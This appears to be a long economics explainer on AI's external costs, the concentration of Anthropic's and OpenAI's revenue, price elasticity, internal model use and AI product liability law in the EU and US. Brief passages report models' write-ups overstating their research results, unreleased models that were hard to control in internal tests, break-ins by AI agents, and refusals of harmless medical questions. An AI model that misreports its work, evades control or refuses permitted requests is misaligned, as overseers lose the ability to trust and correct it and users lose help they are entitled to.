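AI companies and their customers bear most of the cost of the electricity that AI uses. Data centre owners pay for their power, and AI companies pass the cost on to customers or take it out of their profits. Like a bakery's use of flour, high electricity use is not in itself an externality, though it is often listed among AI's external costs.

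The price of AI can leave out its side effects. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities would account for nearly 390 terawatt-hours of the increase, or about three-quarters.

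The climate cost depends on how power companies generate that electricity. At an illustrative 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and $100 of damage per tonne, the harm is 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $15 billion a year for the increase due to AI. Where the law already makes power companies pay for their emissions, the price includes some or all of this cost. Elsewhere, governments could add a carbon tax without knowing anything about AI. If electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and made up a tenth of the cost of supplying an answer, a 4-cent tax would raise that cost by 4%.

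Crowded grids create a more local problem. The agency says that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and that not all of them will be built. If a utility spends $300 million on lines that only a data centre needs and splits the bill evenly among a million customers, each pays $300. If the data centre pays for the lines instead, their cost becomes part of the price of AI.

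When a data centre bids up the price of electricity, other customers lose, but the owners of power stations gain the same amount on each unit those customers still buy. Economists usually leave such transfers out of the calculation of social value. They treat a fall in a translator's rates because of AI the same way, since her clients gain what she loses on the work she keeps. This is reasonable when measuring total value, but it doesn't show whether the result is fair.

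### Benefits to people who don't buy AI

Outsiders can also gain from AI. In the earlier example, hospitals could use the medical researcher's free method. Nobody has a good estimate of what such published research is worth to others, partly because a discovery may take decades to prove useful.

Better computer security is a more immediate example. Suppose it costs $10,000 to search a widely used program with AI, and the search finds a flaw whose repair saves each of a million users $1. The benefit is $1 million, but no single user would pay for the search. Software makers have some reason to pay, because flaws damage their reputation. Martin reported in September that they had been issuing security updates at record rates. The NCSC expects a wave of updates that will address decades of neglected maintenance (*Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, 2026).

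Repairs can also cause disruption. Johnson reports that American policymakers are worried about outages that appear to have come partly from so many updates at once. He also cites Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, who compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush. Organisations that repair old systems may end up safer than they were before AI.

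For now, attackers may have the advantage. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. That month, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen attacks rise on a scale comparable to updates. The agency's November warning suggests that attacks were starting to catch up.

The price would be wrong even if the good and bad effects were equal. Suppose half of all security-related use does $8 of harm to outsiders and the other half brings them $8 of benefit. The average effect is zero, so a single corrective tax would also be zero, leaving too many attacks and too little defence. A tax on everyone would reduce both, so it would be better to penalise attackers and help pay for defence.

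### Cars and cigarettes have externalities too

Drivers cause crashes, pollution and traffic jams, and smokers expose other people to smoke. Governments respond with taxes, compulsory insurance, safety standards and smoking bans, but most buyers still get their cars and cigarettes from ordinary shops. Someone who wants to treat AI as an ordinary consumer good can reasonably ask why its externalities need more than measures like these.

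The harm recorded so far gives little reason to think that AI's externalities are exceptionally large. Emissions and grid costs are familiar problems with familiar remedies, and the known break-ins by AI agents have done far less damage than a year of road accidents. The case that AI's externalities are exceptional therefore depends on the risk of disasters that have not happened.

Such disasters would be hard to insure against even if their average yearly cost were the same as that of car crashes. A million crashes a year at $10,000 each cost $10 billion. A disaster that would do $1 trillion in damage and has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year also costs $10 billion a year on average. A motor insurer can predict next year's crashes quite accurately and pay for them out of next year's premiums. An insurer of the AI disaster would collect $10 billion a year and might owe $1 trillion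 in the third year. It would also have no past claims to base the premium on.

Some AI models are easier to withdraw than others. A company can switch off a model it runs itself more easily than a carmaker can recall a million cars, but an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once people have copied it. Irreversible harm is not unique to AI, though, since carbon dioxide from cars also stays in the air for centuries.

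The harm that AI does is often harder to trace than the harm done by cars. Cars have number plates, and a driver who hits someone usually has insurance. An attacker using an open model doesn't need an account with an AI company, and Johnson reports that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to identify them by their tools. Governments can act without tracing each case, as they did with cigarettes. No doctor can prove which smoker caused a particular person's illness, but researchers could compare the health of many people who had breathed smoke with that of many who hadn't. That method can work for frequent harms such as fraud and cyberattacks, if victims report them, but not for a disaster that has never happened.

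## What does concentrated demand do to estimates of the AI market?

Investors estimating how large the AI market could become have to start from what customers pay, even though the price leaves out harm to outsiders. A small number of customers account for most of that spending, so the average bill is a poor guide to what the next customer will spend.

### Who pays

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports another $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter.

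Very few customers provided most of this money. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus, gives these figures for the year to September 2026 (the averages follow from them):

| Customers | Number | Revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent $100,000 or more | 11,900 | $26.1 billion | $2.2 million |
| Spent less than $100,000 | about 40 million | $9.2 billion | $230 |

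About one customer in 3,400 belonged to the first group, which supplied 74% of revenue. The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each, though none supplied more than 10%. Their share in the third quarter was 21%.

These figures count accounts rather than people, so a software company that builds Claude into its own product is one customer, however many people use the product. The benefits are therefore less concentrated than the revenue.

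Spending also varies between individual users. Rijo reports that people on Claude's Enterprise plan who don't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users who do use it spend about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). This compares the heaviest coders with average office workers, so it exaggerates the gap between a typical programmer and a typical office worker.

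In February 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $2.5 billion. Peterson gives the company's total run rate that month as $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18%. Coding's share was probably larger, since many programmers use Claude through tools from other companies, which pay Anthropic by the token. The 18% figure is also out of date, because Anthropic's revenue has since grown several-fold.

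### What the companies don't separate

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue by how customers pay, not by what they use Claude for. According to Sacra, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion (79%) in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion (21%). Subscriptions include the Pro and Max plans that individuals buy and the Team and Enterprise seats that employers buy. Individuals' subscriptions must therefore make up less than 21% of revenue, but the published figures don't show how much less. Wallstreetcn reports that the prospectus doesn't give the number of active users or paying subscribers, and that Anthropic records the cost of computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense.

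OpenAI depends more on the general public than Anthropic does, which has concentrated on businesses. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue of about $2 billion a month had come from those users, they would have paid only about $2 a month each, and the true average was lower because the total also includes business customers. The total doesn't show how much came from each group, and even a breakdown wouldn't fully separate personal from business use, since some people use personal subscriptions for work.

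Peterson cites OpenAI's finding that firms which already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as many tokens by March 2026. But token growth doesn't measure revenue growth, especially when customers pay by the seat.

He also warns that the companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $20, the AI company could report revenue of $100 or $80. This could matter a lot for Anthropic, which made about 48% of its sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first half of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn.

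### How large could the market become?

A simple estimate multiplies the number of customers by what each one spends. Using illustrative inputs, not measurements:

30 million programmers × $200 a month × 12 months = $72 billion a year

Anthropic alone already makes more than that. Sacra estimates that its revenue had reached a pace of $80 billion a year by the end of October 2026. Either programmers spend more than $200 a month on average or a good part of the money comes from other work, and probably both are true.

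Even so, $72 billion is tiny beside what investors appear to expect. Peterson starts from the price investors paid for a share of each company and works out what revenue would justify it. A dollar earned later is worth less than a dollar today:

value today = cash earned in year t ÷ (1 + required return)^t

If investors require a return of 15% a year, $100 earned ten years from now is worth $25 today. If they require 10%, it is worth $39. Peterson adds up today's value of all future cash, assuming ten years of steady growth, then slow growth. He uses prices from funding rounds in spring 2026, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion.

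With a 15% return, and 25 cents of each dollar of revenue eventually left as cash, OpenAI would need yearly revenue of $1.32 trillion after ten years and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. With a 10% return and 40 cents left as cash, they would need $347 billion and $386 billion respectively, or $733 billion together. About three-quarters of the value in the first case comes from cash earned after the tenth year, so that value depends on how profitable the companies are from the late 2030s on.

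The targets have since risen. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Scaled up to that valuation, Peterson's results imply that Anthropic alone would need about $2.3 trillion a year in the harder case and $600 billion in the easier one.

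One way to reach such totals is for programmers to spend more, and another is for people in other jobs to spend much more than they do now. The numbers of people here are again illustrative, while the spending comes from the evidence above and from the software company that He and colleagues studied:

| Who pays | Number | Spending per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, first estimate | 30 million | $200 | $72 billion |
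| Programmers, at that company's level | 30 million | $856 | $308 billion |
| Programmers, at the level of Claude Code's heaviest users | 30 million | $1,500 | $540 billion |
| Other office workers | 500 million | $75 | $450 billion |

If every programmer in the world spent as much as the heaviest users of Claude Code, the whole industry would take in $540 billion. That is less than the $733 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together need in Peterson's easier case. The largest forecasts therefore depend on a great deal of revenue from outside programming.

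Half a billion office workers at $75 a month would fill the gap, but $75 is the upper limit for the average at firms that chose an Enterprise plan. Many of the world's office workers earn far less than employees of those firms, and their employers would probably pay less. At $20 a month, the figure in the last row falls to $120 billion.

The money could also come out of wages. Suppose AI took over the work of 20 million employees who each earn $50,000 a year. Employers would save $1 trillion a year in wages, and if AI companies collected a quarter of that, they would make $250 billion. This is why some investors compare AI's potential market with payrolls instead of software budgets.

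For that to happen, employers would have to cut their wage bills, but about nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment. AI companies would also have to keep a share of the savings. If several companies' models could do the same work, competition would push the price towards the cost of the computing, however much the employees used to earn.

Royalties and ownership stakes might bring in more, but Peterson found few financial details of such arrangements in public documents, so it is hard to say how much.

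### Why early customers are a poor sample

Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees start using an AI model and spend $500 a month each. Assuming that everyone will spend the same amount gives a forecast of $500,000 a month. But those 50 probably started first because they had the most use for it. If the other 950 later spend $30 a month each, the total is $53,500, about a ninth of the forecast.

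Recent growth can mislead in the same way. According to Sacra, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. At that pace, a customer who spent $100,000 a year would be spending $73 million a year three years later, and few companies could keep up that growth for long. The measure also excludes people on the Pro and Max plans, whose fixed prices leave little room for spending to grow.

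A small change in the period chosen makes a large difference to projected revenue. By Nolan's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Four more quarters of 144% growth would multiply revenue 35-fold, while four of 47% growth would multiply it less than fivefold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown on strong competition from OpenAI and on Claude models that users disliked, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

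His explanation fits how quickly customers move to new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released in the previous six months, according to Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026). Anyone who extends the revenue trend therefore assumes that Anthropic will keep producing models that customers prefer.

Forecasts based on early customers can also be too low. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending per developer on Claude Code rose about 20-fold in nine months. A forecast made from its first bills would have missed nearly all of the eventual demand.

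Comparing groups of customers at the same stage would give a better forecast. If firms that signed up in 2026 spend as much after six months as the 2025 group did at that point, the early customers were probably typical. If each new group spends less at the start and increases its spending more slowly, a forecast based on the first group will be too high.

### Do lower prices raise or lower revenue?

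Forecasts also have to allow for falling prices. The price elasticity of demand measures how much more customers buy when the price falls:

price elasticity = percentage rise in use ÷ percentage fall in price

When elasticity is 1, extra use makes up for the lower price and revenue stays about the same. Above 1, a price cut raises revenue, and below 1, it lowers revenue. For large cuts it is easier to use a version of the formula that assumes a constant elasticity:

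new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

| Elasticity | Revenue after the price halves | Revenue after a 90% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | down 24% | down 60% |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | up 7% | up 26% |
| 2.0 | doubles | rises tenfold |

The best estimate for AI models comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compared suppliers selling the same model and found a short-run elasticity just above 1. Their method avoids confusing the effect of a low price with that of low quality, though the economists say they could not remove every such problem.

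The result applies to one supplier's sales of one model, and elasticity for the whole industry is probably lower. Suppose a supplier sells 100 million tokens at $1 per million, then cuts the price to 90 cents and sells 112 million. Its revenue rises from $100 to $100.80. But if nine million of the extra tokens would otherwise have been bought from rivals at $1 per million, the rivals lose $9 and industry revenue falls by $8.20.

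Demirer and colleagues therefore see little short-run scope for the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find so many more uses for steam power. The same would happen in AI if cheaper tokens led customers to use so many more that total spending or computing rose.

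Demand could respond more to price over several years, since firms need time to redesign products around cheaper tokens. *Demand for LLMs* notes that lasting price cuts may affect demand differently from brief ones. *State of AI* reports signs of a Jevons effect among some cheap, fast models, whose total use rose sharply as developers built them into more products. But new models also improved and attracted publicity, so the growth in their use doesn't isolate the effect of price.

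The price of a given level of ability has fallen about a thousandfold, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly steady because they spent the savings on more capable models. The median ability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage from their 2026 journal article quoted in the newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

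This helps the makers of frontier models only if enough customers want the most capable models. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers chose models close to the frontier, while people using AI for translation or role-play mostly chose much less capable ones. When tokens were ranked by the ability of the model used, even the models at the 90th percentile were well below the best available. Demand for the most expensive models may therefore depend even more on programming than demand for AI in general does.

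So far, growth in use has outweighed price cuts at Anthropic. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Anthropic also released better models and won new customers, so the cuts may not have paid for themselves. If Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the cost of a task by 40%, as the company claims, a customer must run 67% more tasks to spend as much as before.

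The evidence suggests that cutting the price of an existing model barely changes its supplier's revenue in the short run and lowers the industry's total revenue. Revenue has kept growing because customers have found more work for better models. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long that can continue.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

In June 2026, Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described growing complaints from businesses about the cost of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far." In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Savings that small can still be worthwhile. A company that saves 2% on $100 million of costs comes out ahead if its AI bill is under $2 million.

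Axios also repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story calls for some caution because it is second-hand, the client is unnamed, and the sum would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. But even much smaller mistakes would mean that some of today's revenue comes from spending that customers didn't intend and won't repeat.

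Customers can cut back much more easily than Anthropic can. Herrera and Kahn report that many of its contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Customers had committed to just $13.8 billion of future purchases.

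Concentration adds to the risk. If the five largest customers had halved their spending in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $1.8 billion of revenue. If its costs had stayed the same, that would have cut its adjusted operating profit, which excludes pay in shares and some charitable costs, by 70%. But Anthropic has been short of computing capacity, so it might have sold the spare capacity to other customers.

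Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a bad year. Herrera and Kahn report that it is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in return for cheaper tokens. Such contracts make revenue more predictable but lower the price.

The whole industry faces a similar gap between spending now and income later. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that in the third quarter of 2025 America's largest technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Until then they had paid for almost all their AI investment out of profits, but in late 2025 they raised more than $100 billion of new debt.

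Growing businesses normally borrow to invest, and the borrowing doesn't show that the investment is a mistake. But if the income fails to arrive, lenders lose money too. Lenzu points out that the same insurers and pension funds hold many kinds of AI debt, so one disappointment could affect several of their holdings at once. He compares this to the 1990s, when investors were right that computers would raise productivity but many still lost money in the dot-com crash.

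Worries of this kind contributed to a fall in share prices in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, linked the fall to concerns about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

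Share prices can move a long way without any change in how useful AI is. If investors start to require a 15% return instead of 10%, cash due in ten years loses 36% of its present value, even if they expect the same amount. The price of Anthropic's shares rose sharply in two days, although Claude had become no more useful. On Tuesday, November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78. The company sold the shares at $83 the next day, and they closed on Thursday, their first day of trading, at just over $97, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

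### What sales leave out

Revenue also includes sales that the seller would prefer not to make. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken a commercial term without doing any harm, but their payments are a poor measure of AI's benefit to society.

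A more important omission is AI companies' use of their own models. Researchers write code to train models, run experiments and analyse the results, so a better coding model can help its maker build the next one. If the company uses $1 billion of computing to run its own research agents, it records a $1 billion expense and no sale.

Anthropic doesn't publish how much its staff use Claude, but its computing bill could include a great deal of internal use. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. Most of the rest probably went on research, including training new models, and some on free users. The $9.7 billion that Herrera and Kahn give for research computing is larger than this total, so it may include other research costs.

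Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning that AI would do more and more of the work of improving AI. If the plan succeeds, programming tools could matter far more than their sales suggest, and a company might rationally keep scarce chips for its own researchers instead of selling access to customers.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

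Anthropic has been more cautious about what its current models have achieved. In its amended prospectus of November 10, it told investors that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) provides contrary evidence. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented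 it.

The two findings are compatible. A model that can't invent a good training method may still write code for a researcher who can, letting them test twice as many ideas in the same time. Epoch tested whether models could replace the researcher at the hardest step, whereas METR estimated how fast progress was with people and models working together. METR's result is for well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer work may not have sped up as much.

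Faster research wouldn't necessarily make AI companies richer. If every leading company doubled its research speed, none would gain an advantage over the others, and customers might get most of the benefit through better models at lower prices.

Sales figures also leave out models that nobody outside the company can buy. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been hard to control in internal tests, and that some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report relies largely on insiders' accounts, but OpenAI has shown publicly that an unreleased model can produce valuable work. In October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by such a model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems,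 and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error, as Retraction Watch reported.

A company that used its best model only internally might report slower sales growth while its research sped up. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A corrective tax on each sale would not cover any harm the model did, because there would be no sale to tax.

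## Do laws treat AI models as products?

A sales tax does not cover harm from a model that nobody buys, but a law can make a company pay for harm after it happens. How much the victim must prove depends partly on whether the law treats the AI as a product or a service. In many countries, a product's maker is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care, which is called strict or no-fault liability. A service provider, such as an accountant, usually owes compensation only for carelessness.

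Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a user ends up in hospital. If the law treats the chatbot as a product, the user has to show that it was unsafe. If the law treats it as a service, the user has to show that the company did something wrong, such as skipping a test that its competitors run. A company that tested as thoroughly as anyone could therefore be liable if the chatbot is a product but not if it is a service.

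Whether the law labels a model a product also affects its price. Suppose that even careful testing leaves ten such injuries a year among a million subscribers, and each costs $100,000. Under a fault rule, the injured users bear the $1 million. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was not at fault, and it can recover the money by charging each subscriber an extra $1 a year. For this kind of harm, strict liability adds the cost of the harm to the price, as a corrective tax would, without an official having to estimate the harm in advance.

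### What would a defective model be?

A car may be defective because a worker left out a bolt, and an inspector can find the fault by comparing the car with others of the same type. This comparison doesn't work for an AI model, because every copy of the file is identical. Any fault lies in the design or training, and it may appear in only a few answers.

If a model answers ten million medical questions a month and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, it gives 100 dangerous answers a month. Doctors might make more mistakes than that, and a newer model might make fewer, so a court's verdict depends on what it compares the model with.

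Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. The directive sets no permitted error rate. Usefulness is not part of this test, so a model that writes dull essays is not defective. The release of a better model doesn't by itself make an older one defective. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough to make a dangerous chatbot safe.

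Unpredictable output doesn't exempt an AI company from liability under the directive, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The directive also covers any reasonably foreseeable use, including some kinds of misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The maker of a general model doesn't choose what people ask it, but it would struggle to argue that medical questions were unforeseeable.

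A maker escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence could matter more for frontier models than for ordinary consumer goods, and AI companies may rely on it often, because researchers still can't fully explain how models work. But the test appears to cover the whole period in which the maker controls the product. If so, a company that runs a model on its own computers could no longer use the defence once researchers had found the defect, even if nobody could have found it at launch.

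### Europe's new rules

The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product in the EU, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It treats AI providers as manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October, but that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

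The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model launched that November would therefore seem to fall under the 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Substantially modifying the model would bring it under the new rules. The gap should close quickly, since customers move to new models fast.

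Victims must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard for someone who can't inspect the model. Courts can therefore order the company to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if it fails to do so. If the case is still too technical for the victim to prove, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works internally. The company may try to rebut the presumption.

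Easier proof helps only with damage the directive covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. To recover lost money, the customer has to rely on the contract or other national law.

### American courts and a stalled bill

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case brought by the mother of a teenage boy who died by suicide. The company, whose app lets people talk to chatbot characters, argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply.

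In May 2025, a federal trial judge allowed the product claims to proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it. The mother had complained about three design choices. She said the app didn't confirm users' ages, didn't let them exclude indecent content and made its characters seem human. The judge drew on an earlier Florida case in which a pedestrian said the Lyft app had distracted a driver. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not any message it carried.

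The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot. An app can check ages without changing its conversations, but training a model to seem human changes almost everything it writes. The EU directive raises a similar difficulty because it counts AI systems as products but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. It leaves unclear whether a chatbot's bad medical advice is information or the behaviour of a faulty product.

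The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, objects that the ruling analyzed the question only cursorily, although courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that a flood of such lawsuits could destroy the AI industry, but also that early victories like this one may come to nothing.

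The ruling has limited weight because the judge had to assume at that stage that the mother's allegations were true, and one trial court's view doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make every AI system a product under federal law. A victim could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. Strict liability would apply if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Like the EU directive, the bill accounts for AI's unpredictability by including unexpected skills and behaviours in its definition of "design".

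For most design claims, the victim would have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative. In the example of the 100 dangerous answers, suppose extra training would have cut them to 50 but made the model refuse one in 20 harmless medical questions. To decide whether the extra training was a reasonable alternative, the court would have to weigh the 50 dangerous answers it would have prevented against the half a million refusals it would have caused.

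The bill covers more kinds of loss than the EU directive does:

| Loss to an individual | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological harm | If medically recognised | Yes, more broadly |
| Damage to private property | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No | Yes |
| Lost money, with no injury or damage | No | Yes |
| Damaged reputation | No | Yes |

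In August 2026, the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk listed the AI LEAD Act as introduced but no further along. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, its Senate sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### When the law looks at capability instead

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and these duties apply before anyone has been hurt. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties respond to the model's capability and reach, because a fault in one very capable model can spread through thousands of products and affect people who never use it.

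A code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report compares these measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

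The same model can be a product under the directive and a systemic risk under the AI Act, and the two laws may reinforce each other. If a company breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred, courts must presume that its product is defective. It is unclear whether courts will count the systemic-risk duties as such rules.

China's draft export controls treat AI as strategic technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft list has 23 entries, including technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would face restrictions on deploying a listed model abroad, but not on serving foreigners through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October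 2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

The controls exist because a model is a file that people can copy. Someone abroad who obtains the file can study it and run it out of the seller's reach, while a customer who buys only answers depends on the seller for each one. The draft therefore restricts transfers of the file but not sales of the model's output. It does not address whether the model is safe for the person using it.

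### Harm that product liability can't reach

Product liability works well for cases like the one alleged in *Garcia*, with an identifiable victim, a serious injury, a known product and a company able to pay. It works much less well when many people each suffer a small harm. Suppose AI-written spam wastes $2 worth of time a year for each of 50 million people. The total is $100 million, but nobody would sue over $2, and few people could say which model wrote the spam. Group lawsuits can combine small claims, but they don't make the spam easier to trace, and the EU directive doesn't cover wasted time.

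Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has, even though the directive forbids financial caps on what a maker owes. It allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably funded without public money. The American bill would let victims sue whoever had deployed the model, such as a hospital, if the developer couldn't pay. That would help after an ordinary bankruptcy, but after a very large disaster the hospital would probably run out of money too.

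The directive covers some criminal misuse of products. If a burglar gets in by exploiting a flaw in a smart lock, the lock's maker can still be liable even though the burglar is also to blame. It is much harder to hold an AI company liable if the burglar used its model to find the flaw. The victim would have to identify the model, then persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect such a model to refuse. Most victims would be unable to identify the model, because such attackers are hard to trace. Companies, which are the victims of many cyberattacks, can't claim under the directive at all.

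The directive may also fail to cover harm from break-ins during testing. A maker escapes liability if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which may well be true of an unreleased model. Victims would then need another legal basis, such as negligence. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents involving agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm before a commercial launch.

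The EU had planned a second law for AI, the AI Liability Directive, but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her reply addresses prevention better than compensation, because the AI Act can require precautions and impose fines but doesn't provide compensation for victims.

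### Small developers and open models

Strict rules may be hardest on small companies. If testing, legal advice and insurance cost $50,000 a year, a firm with $500,000 in sales spends a tenth of its revenue on them, while for Anthropic the same sum would be a negligible share. Januschewsky, who is about to test his own email app, argues that the new product rules matter more than the AI Act for small software firms. Developers who give a model away have another worry, because the release earns them no money to pay for damages.

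The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds that software into something it sells, the business is liable for the defects. The cost therefore falls on whoever earns money from the product, and victims can still sue that business.

But many open-weight models may not qualify for the open-source exemption. The directive describes open-source software as software that anyone may use, change and pass on, whereas some open-weight licences restrict what people can do with the model. A free product can also be part of a commercial activity, so a company that releases a model to attract customers to its cloud service might be liable for it.

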